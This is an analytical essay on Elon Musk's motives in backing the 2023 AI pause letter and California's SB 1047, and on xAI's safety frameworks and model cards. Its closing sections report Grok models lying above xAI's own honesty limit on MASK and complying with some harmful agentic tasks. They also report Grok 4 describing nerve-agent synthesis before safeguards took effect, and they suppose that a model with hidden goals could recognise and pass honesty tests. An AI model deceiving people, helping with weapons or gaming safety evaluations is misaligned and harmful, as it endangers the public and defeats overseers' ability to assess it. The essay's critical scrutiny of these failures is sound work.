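The pause would not have affected xAI in 2023. xAI had no model to hold back, and if every developer had paused for six months from 22 March, it could still have hired, bought chips and trained models up to the level of GPT-4, which the limit allowed. Its first model came out about six weeks after the pause would have ended, when GPT-4 was still the most capable model. NTD reported that Musk, in a discussion on Twitter on the day of the launch, said xAI's work was at an early stage compared with OpenAI's. The institute said in its FAQ that the pause concerned "a very small pool of actors", which did not yet include xAI.

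The pause might have affected OpenAI, its obvious target, less than people assumed. *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT*, published by Wired, quoted an early draft of the letter that referred to "the currently-being-trained GPT-5". Wired updated the article after the institute corrected the text, and added a statement from OpenAI that it was not training GPT-5. On 13 April Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training it "and won't for some time", according to SiliconANGLE (2023). He also said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though Business Insider quoted him as agreeing with parts of its thrust.

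If Altman was telling the truth, the pause would have barred OpenAI from starting something it did not plan to start soon. The pause would have formally applied to OpenAI immediately, but its practical effect depended on how long "some time" was. Musk's motive, however, depends on what he believed when he signed. If he had read the early draft, he had reason to think the pause would interrupt the training of OpenAI's next model.

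Even a fully effective pause would not have let xAI catch up. Responding to a worry about other countries, the institute said six months was too short for anyone else to catch up. The same reasoning applies to xAI, which took about two years from its incorporation to come close to the frontier. A six-month pause could have shortened that time by six months at most.

The words "at least" made the proposal more valuable to a company that was behind. Governments could have kept a moratorium in place for years, giving xAI time to reach GPT-4's level while OpenAI waited. After that, the limit would have held xAI back too, so a purely strategic owner would have wanted the halt to last only until his company caught up. Nobody had to decide in 2023 how long a halt should last, so Musk never had to show whether he wanted it to continue past that point.

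### Hoffman's objection and Musk's reply

Reid Hoffman had a stake in the matter as a competitor when he objected in July that Musk had signed the pause letter while accelerating his own effort. But in the same conversation with Metz and McBride, he called Musk one of the great entrepreneurs of our time and said Musk had the credentials to advance AI.

The charge of hypocrisy fails if taken literally, because the signatories asked for a halt to work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and Musk was working far below that level. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, a follower that races while the leader waits is doing its part. Hoffman's remark is more damaging as a criticism that Musk was asking other people to give up something when he had nothing comparable to give up himself.

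Musk's first explanation came before Hoffman's criticism. On 17 April he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that OpenAI with Microsoft, and Google with DeepMind, were the two heavyweights in AI, and that he would try to create a third option, though he was "starting very late in the game". TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He’ll Launch ChatGPT Rival* quotes him as saying that he had built OpenAI as a counterweight to Google but then took his "eye off the ball", and that it had become a closed, profit-seeking company under Microsoft's influence. He also complained that OpenAI was training ChatGPT to be politically correct, which he equated with training it to lie. The three explanations don't fully cover this last motive, because someone could want a chatbot with different politics without fearing extinction or caring about market share.

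When asked about the pause at a technology conference in Paris in June, Musk said that he had not expected anyone to agree to it, but that he wanted to say "for the record" that there should be one (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). On the day he launched xAI, he said that he would press pause on superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so he had decided to "grow an AI in a good way" (NBC San Diego, *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*).

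Musk's June remark weakens two explanations for his signature. If he expected the letter to have no effect, he gave up nothing by signing it, so his signature is poor evidence of sincere concern. It is equally poor evidence that he signed to slow his competitors, because he couldn't have been counting on a pause to help him catch up. However, he made the remark after the pause had failed, and he may have been more hopeful in March. He could also have expected the letter to hurt OpenAI without a pause, by drawing regulators' attention. Within days of the letter, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group whose founder had signed it, asked the Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases.

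### Reason or excuse

Musk could sign the letter and still hire engineers without contradicting himself if he would most like everyone to stop but would rather compete than stand aside while others race. He could then argue that he must take part because a pause will not happen. Altman had already made nearly the same argument in a May 2015 email to Musk.

But the failure of a pause is not enough to support the conclusion. By entering the race, Musk added a competitor, which can raise the risk in Armstrong's model. He therefore also had to assume that his lab would be enough better than the existing ones to offset any added risk.

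He offered two arguments for that premise. One was about concentration of power, a concern his employees shared. Kyle Kosic, who had come to xAI from OpenAI, said the biggest danger was a couple of companies monopolising AI (McBride and Metz, 2023, *Elon Musk asks why there’s no ‘massive evidence of aliens’*). This view is reasonable, but OpenAI is a bad precedent for it. Musk helped found that lab to break up Google's dominance, and by his own account it became the second of the two giants that worried him.

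Musk's other argument was that an AI designed to be "maximally curious" would protect humanity because humanity is more interesting than its absence. He preferred this to programming in morality, which would require someone to choose whose morality to use and which he feared could be inverted. But an AI could be curious about people and still treat them badly, just as biologists find mice interesting and still experiment on them. Musk presented no test of the idea when he launched xAI, so it was a weak reason to add another lab to a race he considered dangerous.

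Musk's arguments could be weak but sincere, so their quality doesn't settle whether they were an excuse. A better test is whether he did things he would have done only if he really wanted a pause. The simplest would have been to promise that xAI would observe the same limit if the leading developers accepted it. The promise wouldn't bind xAI if the others refused, and if they accepted, someone who most wanted a general pause would get what he wanted. The reports of his appearances in April, June and July contain no such promise. His statement "If I could press pause, I would" comes close, but it doesn't commit him to anything.

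Musk's calls for restraint were uneven once he had an AI company of his own. He told Carlson that he was a "big fan" of regulating AI, and in Paris he again called for strong rules. At xAI's July launch he took a milder position, suggesting that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before moving to oversight in consultation with industry. He also said a self-regulatory body like the film industry's trade association would be useful. In the same conversation he predicted superintelligence within five or six years, so the study period he suggested would have taken up a large part of the time he expected to remain before it arrived.

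The letter Musk had signed four months earlier called for dramatically faster work on AI governance, and for a government moratorium if companies refused to stop. The change is hard to explain by growing alarm. He may have been speaking loosely in a long conversation, and some of what he said that evening suggests he was still worried. He told the two congressmen who joined him that he had spent much of a recent trip to China discussing AI safety with senior leaders, and that he thought Beijing would be open to an international framework. He had little commercial reason to raise AI safety there.

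### Six months later

No developer paused. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (21 September 2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre said that AI companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when or how a slowdown might happen. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who had signed the letter, wrote that there had been plenty of talk and no new laws. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) observed that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster.

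The organisers nevertheless counted the letter as a partial success, citing congressional hearings, emergency White House meetings and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. They could not show how much of this the letter had caused. Jaan Tallinn, a member of the institute's board, said he had supported the letter to make experts' fears known and to see how people responded. This makes Musk's June remark look less cynical, because at least one person close to the project had also been thinking about public opinion, and Musk was not unusual in signing a demand he expected developers to ignore.

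By then the institute was calling for binding rules. It wanted governments to register large concentrations of computing power and to license AI systems only after their developers had proved them safe. Eight well-known signatories, including Bengio, Russell and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, supplied statements for the anniversary. Musk was not one of them, though the institute may not have asked him. Because he now owned a new AI lab, a statement from him in favour of licensing would have been far stronger evidence of his support for restraint than his signature in March. When xAI released its first model in November, Fortune (2023) still mentioned that he had signed the letter.

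### Scoring the episode

Measured against the predictions for the three explanations, the letter is less informative than its fame suggests.

| Prediction | Musk's conduct in 2023 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Form of restraint backed | A halt above a level that OpenAI had reached and xAI had not, with lasting oversight of all large developers | Nothing, since all three explanations predict the signature |
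| Conduct at home | Founded a lab and signed without mentioning it, then took on a safety adviser | Strategic slowing, slightly |
| Consistency over time | Urged strong regulation in April and June, and a few years of study first in July | None of the three clearly |
| When the rule would bind xAI | The question did not arise | No evidence |

The third row is the most surprising. If Musk wanted to slow his rivals, he should have been keenest on restraint while xAI was far behind, yet he softened in July, when it had no product. If he was sincerely concerned, his position should have followed his view of the danger, and he still expected superintelligence within a few years. The most likely explanation is ordinary self-interest, without any plan to hold back rivals, because regulation became less attractive once he had a company that regulators would supervise.

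Musk was already feuding with OpenAI when the letter appeared. On 17 February, more than a month earlier, he had tweeted that OpenAI had become a "maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft", as Fortune (2023) reported. Five months after the tweet, he said that xAI was "definitely in competition" with OpenAI. But he usually attacked Google at the same time, and he did not help write the letter, which thousands of people with no grudge against OpenAI also signed. Hostility may have made signing more satisfying, but everything he did that year can be explained without it.

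## Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 in August 2024

Musk's endorsement of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, is better evidence of his motives than his support for the pause letter, because the state could have enforced the bill against xAI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. Musk endorsed it on 26 August, two days before the state Assembly voted.

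SB 1047 would have let developers train models as powerful as they liked, provided they took precautions and did not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It was therefore not a pause, but unlike the pause letter, it would have been enforceable.

### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic step) and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. For fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on new data, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year, but the dollar thresholds would have changed only with inflation.

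The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It also included harm on that scale from an AI system that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

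| Stage | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| Before training | Secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a safety protocol that included tests for critical harm |
| Before release | Assess the model, keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, add safeguards, and hold the model back if the risk was unreasonable |
| Every year | Review the protocol, send the attorney general a statement of compliance signed by a senior executive, and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor |
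| After a safety incident | Report it to the attorney general within 72 hours |

Developers could black out trade secrets and dangerous details in the published protocol and audit report, but the attorney general could ask for the full versions. Reportable incidents included the theft of a model and a model acting without a user's request, if either made critical harm more likely.

The bill also protected whistleblowers. A developer could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the state's Labor Commissioner about violations or unreasonable risks, or punish them for doing so. The protection also covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. Developers had to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

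The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for a repeat violation. These penalties would have started in 2026. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have considered whether its safety protocol was worse than those of companies with similarly powerful models. This mattered especially for a company with weak safeguards, which could not have defended itself by pointing out that it was small or new.

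### Amendments, passage and veto

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety as a co-sponsor. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was also xAI's safety adviser, so Musk could easily have learned about the bill from someone who supported it. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, which wanted a public computing cluster so that startups and academics could do AI research.

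Legislators softened the bill before the final votes. They dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, which could have charged developers fees. They replaced a certificate that executives would have signed under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement. They also narrowed the ban on releasing dangerous models, but brought the first independent audits forward from 2028 to 2026. *Landmark bill aimed at stopping AI from causing ‘severe harm’* (Ghaffary, 2024) reports that Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI employees, had suggested several of the amendments.

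The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended version by 30 to 9 the next day, according to Wikipedia's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill needed 41 votes in the 80-member Assembly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. He argued that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used its AI in high-risk settings, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses of a large model.

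Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe. He said that developers must adopt safety protocols and that a California-only approach might be justified. But he said any law should be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believed in oversight of massive corporations. A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53.

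Newsom was right that the threshold excluded many models, since no model on the market in August 2024 is known to have reached it. But that is a reason to regulate more models, and the companies lobbying him wanted him to regulate fewer. He also noted in his message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which very likely influenced his decision.

### What Musk wrote

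Musk endorsed SB 1047 in a single post on X, which Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* quoted in full. He called the decision "a tough call" that would make some people upset, but wrote that, "all things considered", California "should probably pass" the bill. He added that he had advocated for AI regulation for over 20 years, and compared it to regulating any other product or technology that might endanger the public.

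Musk's post clearly supported the bill, though in hedged terms. He didn't discuss its provisions, ask for changes, or mention xAI or OpenAI. He made a general argument about dangerous products, much milder than his warnings about human extinction. His claim to have advocated AI regulation for over 20 years is doubtful, because his best-known early warning, at MIT, was in October 2014, less than ten years before the post.

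Musk seems to have said little more. Fox Business, Ghaffary and Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk backs California’s AI safety bill, citing risk to the public*, all quoted only this post from him about the bill. Newsom then had the bill for a month, which gave Musk plenty of time to argue for it if he wanted it to become law.

### No position from xAI

xAI does not appear to have taken a position on SB 1047 as a company. Some of the bill's supporters counted xAI as an ally, but they seem to have inferred this from Musk's post.

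A Senate committee analysis from spring 2024, reproduced by CalMatters, lists about 40 organisations in favour of SB 1047 and nine against. xAI is on neither list. Small AI companies such as Imbue and Elicit had registered support, so doing so was evidently not difficult. But the analysis is weak evidence about xAI's position because it is so early. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic are also missing from it, and all four had made their views known by the end of August.

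There is also no sign that xAI lobbied for the bill. Ghaffary reported that OpenAI, the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had registered lobbyists working on it. She named them as critics of the bill, so the fact that she didn't mention xAI does not prove that it had no lobbyist. Still, reporters would probably have mentioned it if xAI had been lobbying for a bill that most of the industry opposed.

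On 9 September, at least 113 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed a letter urging Newsom to sign the bill, according to Wikipedia's article on the act. They acted as individuals, as Musk did, though he could have signed for xAI.

### When the bill would have applied to xAI

Simple arithmetic shows that Musk could not reasonably have expected xAI to stay below the threshold, where endorsing the bill would have had no downside for the company. As Hetzner noted, xAI had just opened its Memphis data centre, Colossus, which began with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, but large training runs achieve only part of that, and 40% is a reasonable assumption.

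The cluster could therefore perform about 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, so the bill Musk endorsed could apply to a model trained on his new cluster for about a month.

The bill's $100 million cost threshold would not have exempted xAI. Running 100,000 chips for 29 days uses 69.6 million chip-hours, which would cost more than $100 million at any cloud price above about $1.44 per chip-hour. At an assumed price of $2, it would cost about $139 million.

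The models xAI later released fit this calculation. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP to train Grok 2 and 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 3. The table converts these estimates into days on Colossus as it was in August 2024.

| Model | Estimated training computing (FLOP) | Share of the threshold | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 (August 2024) | 3.0 × 10^25 | 30% | 9 |
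| SB 1047's threshold | 10^26 | 100% | 29 |
| Grok 3 (February 2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460% | 133 |

Grok 2, which xAI released the same month as Musk's post, would have been exempt. Grok 3 would have been far over the bill's compute threshold, and it was the first model to exceed it according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). So on the best public estimates, SB 1047 would have applied to xAI before any of its rivals.

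The ranking is less certain than the fact that xAI would have been covered. Epoch AI based its Grok estimates on xAI's hardware and public statements, and rates them as high-precision. It inferred the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. GPT-4.5 came out in the same month as Grok 3 and could also have crossed the threshold. Rivals could have been training larger models that outsiders didn't know about.

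If SB 1047 had become law, it would normally have taken effect on 1 January 2025. Even with 200,000 chips for the whole run, xAI must have started training Grok 3 before then, so it would probably have avoided the duties that applied before training. But it would have had to assess the model and add safeguards before releasing it in February, and then send the attorney general a compliance statement within 30 days. Its next large training run would have needed a published safety protocol from the start.

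At $2 per chip-hour, the computing for Grok 3 would have cost about $640 million, so under SB 1047 xAI could have been fined up to $64 million for a first serious violation from 2026 onwards and up to $192 million for a repeat, nearly twice its estimated annualised revenue in 2024. xAI's investors were willing to pay for Colossus, so the company could have survived such a fine, but a court order to withdraw a model would have been more serious.

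### Whether moving to Texas would have helped

Six weeks before the endorsement, Musk had announced that he would move the headquarters of X and SpaceX from California to Texas. SB 1047 applied regardless of where a company had its headquarters, so he was not supporting a law that his companies could avoid by moving.

SB 1047's definition of a developer included any person or company that trained a covered model, regardless of location. OpenAI had warned that the bill would drive people out of the state. Wiener had replied that moving would not help companies because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, as PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill* reported.

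xAI was a good example. It was incorporated in Nevada and trained its models in Tennessee, but it sold Grok to Californians through X. A court might have questioned whether California could regulate the training itself, which took place in another state. California's authority over the release of a product to its own residents would have been much harder to challenge. To escape the law, xAI would have had to stop offering its large models in California, at a heavy cost to an AI company that was short of users.

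Musk had not announced a move for xAI, and the company was expanding in California that summer. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported on 5 August that X would move its San Francisco staff to San Jose and to a new office in Palo Alto that it would share with xAI. Tesla had similarly moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021 but kept an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, according to Fortune (2024).

Moving the work to another of Musk's companies would not have reliably avoided liability either. The bill required courts to hold affiliated companies all responsible if they had deliberately arranged their structure to avoid liability and that structure would have obstructed a penalty.

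Musk's announcement that X and SpaceX would move their headquarters to Texas shows how badly he was getting on with Newsom and Wiener. He was protesting against a new California law on LGBTQ+ students. CBS News' *Elon Musk says X, SpaceX headquarters will relocate to Texas from California* reported that Newsom mocked him online with the words "You bent the knee" and that Wiener asked whether the move would be a "fake temper tantrum". Wiener wrote SB 1047 and had ridiculed Musk only a month before Musk backed it, so Musk is unlikely to have endorsed the bill as a favour.

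### How the other developers lined up

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Anthropic gave it cautious support. The positions in this table come from Ghaffary and CalMatters (2024). The computing figures are Epoch AI's estimates for each company's largest known model at the time.

| Developer | Largest known training run by August 2024 (FLOP) | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Opposed |
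| OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 (GPT-4o) | Opposed |
| Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | Opposed |
| Anthropic | 3.6 × 10^25 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | Cautiously in favour |
| xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 (Grok 2) | No known company position, though Musk was in favour |

All five companies were below the bill's threshold and likely to cross it. The bill therefore did not set a limit that OpenAI had reached and xAI had not, which is what made the pause letter suspicious. The two companies with the smallest figures are the two whose leaders backed the bill, but the differences are well within the margin of error, so they don't show that the bill favoured smaller developers.

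OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks involved national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and push engineers to leave California (OpenAI, 2024). It supported the aim of developing AI safely and cited the voluntary commitments it had made to the White House. Wiener replied that he would also prefer Congress to act but did not expect it to, and that the bill only required large developers to do what they had already promised. OpenAI was not against all state regulation, as it endorsed a different California bill, AB 3211, on the day of Musk's post, according to BTW Media.

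Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh the costs" and said it could feasibly comply. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that Google and Meta had both written to legislators with concerns. Meta argued that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development, according to Intelligize's *Consensus Yet to Form on California’s Approach to AI Regulation*.

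Meta is the most useful comparison to xAI because it also trailed the leading AI companies. Meta opposed SB 1047, which it should have welcomed if the bill had been a good way for trailing companies to slow the leaders. This suggests that being behind was not enough to make a company support the bill, so Musk's support needs another explanation.

The comparison between Meta and xAI is imperfect because Meta let anyone download and modify its Llama models, while xAI offered Grok 2 as a service that it controlled. The bill required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but their duty to take reasonable care extended to some copies that other people had modified. Meta therefore risked liability for harms it could not easily prevent. Its opposition suggests that the bill did not suit every company that was behind in AI, but the bill could still have suited xAI.

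### Timing and the feud with OpenAI

Musk's post came five days after OpenAI's letter and three weeks after he sued OpenAI for a second time. The timing makes it reasonable to ask whether he backed the bill because OpenAI opposed it.

When Musk endorsed SB 1047, OpenAI was already in trouble with its own former employees, several of whom supported the bill. Hetzner reported that one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, claimed nearly half of the company's AI governance staff had left. Kokotajlo had also given up his OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement that would have stopped him from talking about the company. The bill's whistleblower protections would therefore have been especially awkward for OpenAI, and Musk could present himself as the responsible one.

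But a simpler reason to post that week was that the legislative session was about to end and the Assembly was about to vote. Anyone who wanted to influence the result had to speak up within days, whatever OpenAI had done. If Musk's main aim had been to embarrass OpenAI, he missed an opportunity by not mentioning that a company founded to make AI safe was now opposing a safety bill. The bill would also have applied to xAI in the same way as to OpenAI, so supporting it was a poor way to hurt OpenAI alone.

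### How much the endorsement cost him

Musk's endorsement is good evidence of his motives only if it required a real sacrifice. It did, because the bill would have imposed enforceable duties on xAI's next major model. A strategic owner who was indifferent to the risks would have done better to keep quiet and let OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose the bill. If the bill failed, xAI would then have escaped the duties without anyone blaming Musk.

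Musk's endorsement also put him at odds with his political and business allies. He had endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, and Wiener was presenting the bill partly as protection against a Trump presidency. Wiener told Semafor that Trump and his team did not care about protecting the public from AI, and that any president could cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. Prominent investors, including Marc Andreessen, opposed the bill. Musk predicted that his decision would upset people, and he probably meant people whose goodwill was useful to him.

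There is also a strong case that the endorsement required little of Musk. He wrote one post, more than six months after Wiener introduced the bill and after other people had negotiated the amendments. xAI did not put its name to the bill and is not known to have lobbied for it. Complying would have cost xAI little compared with its other expenses, and Anthropic, a direct competitor, had just said that it could comply.

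A veto was also a real possibility. Newsom had warned against overregulation in May, according to CalMatters. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi and other members of California's congressional delegation had already criticised the bill, and OpenAI noted in its letter that members of the delegation had taken "the rare step" of urging Newsom to veto it. Hetzner reported that business lobbyists had also urged a veto the week before Musk's post. Musk could have expected to get credit for supporting regulation without having to obey it.

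The possibility of a veto reduced the risk Musk took by endorsing SB 1047 but did not remove it. If he thought Newsom was as likely to sign as not, the expected burden on xAI was half what it would have been if Newsom were certain to sign. Musk also had to consider that his post might make the bill more likely to succeed. Many opponents portrayed the bill as a Democratic attack on innovation, and support from a famous entrepreneur who backed Trump made that harder to argue. The lateness of the post also counts less against him than it seems to, because an endorsement just before a vote can have more effect than one in February.

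Musk's conduct in the month after the vote is harder to excuse. The bill then needed only Newsom's signature, but Musk seems to have stopped supporting it publicly. He may have thought, perhaps correctly, that Newsom would not listen to him after their quarrel, but xAI could still have sent a letter, as its competitors had. It would have been better still for the letter to commit xAI to following the bill's main requirements even if Newsom vetoed it, which would have cost little compared with Colossus.

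The endorsement therefore went somewhat against Musk's own interests. It is the best evidence of sincere concern from between xAI's founding and August 2024, and clearly better evidence than his signature on the pause letter. It shows that he was willing to accept regulation of his own company, but not that he was willing to work to bring it about.

### The endorsement against the predictions

| Prediction | Musk's conduct in 2024 | What it favours |
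|---|---|---|
| Form of restraint backed | Binding duties for every large developer, with disclosure and enforcement, above a threshold that no known model had reached | Sincere concern |
| Conduct at home | xAI built a cluster that could cross the threshold in a month, and took no known position on the bill | Strategic slowing, slightly |
| Consistency over time | Backed a specific law as xAI was catching up, after suggesting a few years of study in July 2023 | Sincere concern, with some support for the feud |
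| When the rule would bind xAI | Supported it without asking for an exemption or delay, though a veto was possible | Sincere concern, moderately |

A strategic attempt to slow rivals is the weakest explanation for Musk's endorsement. SB 1047 was a poor tool for raising rivals' costs because it would have imposed the same duties on xAI. Musk may have expected xAI to comply carelessly while more cautious companies spent time and money complying properly, but that plan would have been risky because the attorney general could have used those companies' higher standards as evidence against xAI.

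The change in the third row has several possible explanations. Musk went from suggesting years of study to supporting a specific law while xAI was becoming a more serious competitor, which is the opposite of what strategic slowing predicts. A growing fear of AI could explain the change, but so could his worsening dispute with OpenAI, which he sued twice in the months before his post. xAI's safety adviser also ran the bill's co-sponsor, and Musk may have trusted his judgement.

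## xAI's own safety practice from 2024 to 2026

After SB 1047 was vetoed, xAI was still free to take the bill's main precautions, and a sincerely worried owner would have had good reason to do so.

xAI had already promised to take one of them. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other developers agreed to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer sets out which dangers it will test for, what results it will accept and what it will do if a model falls short.

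### A draft that exempted Grok 4

xAI met the deadline with a draft. In March 2025, METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frontier safety policies, and xAI's was the only one still labelled a draft.

xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 10 February, named several respected tests but set no limits. Where a limit should have been, xAI wrote "X%" and gave an example. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, the example was 15%, while expert virologists average 22.1%. xAI said it would choose the real limits later.

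The draft applied only to "future models not currently in development", and by xAI's own dates, it never applied to any model the company released. xAI dated the start of Grok 4's training to about September 2024 in a disclosure attached to its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) that December, so the draft exempted Grok 4. The first model on xAI's list to start training after the draft was Grok 4.1, which came out in November 2025, after a final framework had replaced the draft.

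xAI had promised an updated version within three months, which meant by 10 May. It published one on 20 August, more than three months late, and released its most capable model in the meantime.

### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (also called a system card), a report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such reports an industry standard and contrasted the omission with Musk's warnings about AI.

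Researchers at rival laboratories objected to xAI's release of Grok 4. Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor, but that xAI had released the model "without any documentation of their safety testing", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic conceded that Google and OpenAI had recently published some system cards late, but said that they at least assessed safety before release and documented their findings, as Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported.

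Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, replied that it was "false" that xAI had done no tests for dangerous capabilities. If he was right, xAI had test results that it could easily have published with the model.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared on 20 August, more than five weeks after the model. It shows why the delay mattered. Grok 4 scored 60% on the text questions of the virology test, far above the experts, and xAI called biology its "area of highest concern". Its conclusion that the model posed a low risk therefore depended on safeguards. With these in place, Grok 4 answered no more than 1% of harmful requests in xAI's main tests, even when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat safeguards. When Grok 4 worked as an agent, taking actions by itself, it went along with 14% of harmful tasks.

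Those safeguards were probably not in place at launch. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, argues that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails in July. The post also reports that the model still described how to make sarin, a nerve agent, in the week after the card came out, and stopped soon afterwards. These were one critic's informal tests, but an anonymous researcher quoted by Futurism had reached the same conclusion about the guardrails in July.

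The blog also noticed that xAI quietly removed the UK AI Security Institute's name from the card within two days of publishing it. The first version had credited the institute with testing Grok 4's hacking abilities. xAI kept the claim that third-party testing had found the model less able than a human professional, but no longer identified the tester.

### What the final framework required

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on the same day as the card, set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a set that xAI built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It also had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. In one example, the model plays a zoo's marketing assistant,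 and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths.

The limit on weapons questions is a sensible target, although xAI did not say whether it applied when users tried jailbreaks. The honesty limit is much weaker, since a company could meet it with a model that lied 49% of the time. AI Lab Watch pointed out that MASK measures whether a model will lie when told to support a conclusion, which has little to do with whether it has dangerous goals of its own. A model with such goals might recognise the test and answer honestly, so passing is poor evidence of safety.

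xAI also weakened several promises. In February it had written that it "would immediately notify" the authorities of an imminent catastrophe, and that it would shut down a system if continuing to run it made a catastrophe unjustifiably more likely. In August it wrote that it "may" do these things. Both versions allowed xAI to release a model that did badly on a test if it expected the benefits to outweigh the risks. Responsibility for managing the risks lay with unnamed "risk owners", and no outsider had the power to stop a release.

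The August version was an important improvement on the draft. It applied to existing models and described filters that block help with specific steps towards biological and chemical weapons. xAI had identified those steps with the research organisation RAND, SecureBio and others.

xAI's claim about security was less convincing. It said that its protections were enough to stop a motivated non-state actor, such as a criminal group, from stealing critical information about its models. AI Lab Watch noted that, on the same day, news broke that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. A week later Musk said that an engineer had taken the company's entire code. Neither incident shows that anyone stole a model, but a company that cannot protect its code from an employee has probably not secured its models against determined thieves.

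### Two models over the honesty limit

xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a new coding model, is dated six days after the framework. According to AI Lab Watch, the model lied 71.9% of the time on MASK, above the framework's 50% limit. xAI argued that this was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model as a general assistant. That may be true, but the framework made no exception for coding models. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach in the week Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI companies to follow their own safety policies.

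In September xAI released Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model that can reason before answering or reply immediately. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so the model was over the limit when it replied without reasoning.

xAI had also found a partial remedy. When it added a short instruction telling the model to be truthful, the rates fell to 21% and 54%. It recommended that developers use such an instruction where honesty was especially important, but it had not put one in the standard instructions it deployed with the model. Only a month earlier, it had written in its framework that it directly instructed its models not to deceive. Perhaps xAI worried that the instruction would make the model worse at other tasks, but it gave no such reason. This is stronger evidence against Musk's priorities than a missed deadline, because competitive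 pressure hardly explains leaving out a few lines of text.

xAI deserves some credit for publishing results that broke its own rule, and for producing cards promptly that autumn. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, again described safety tests carried out before release.

### Grok's public failures

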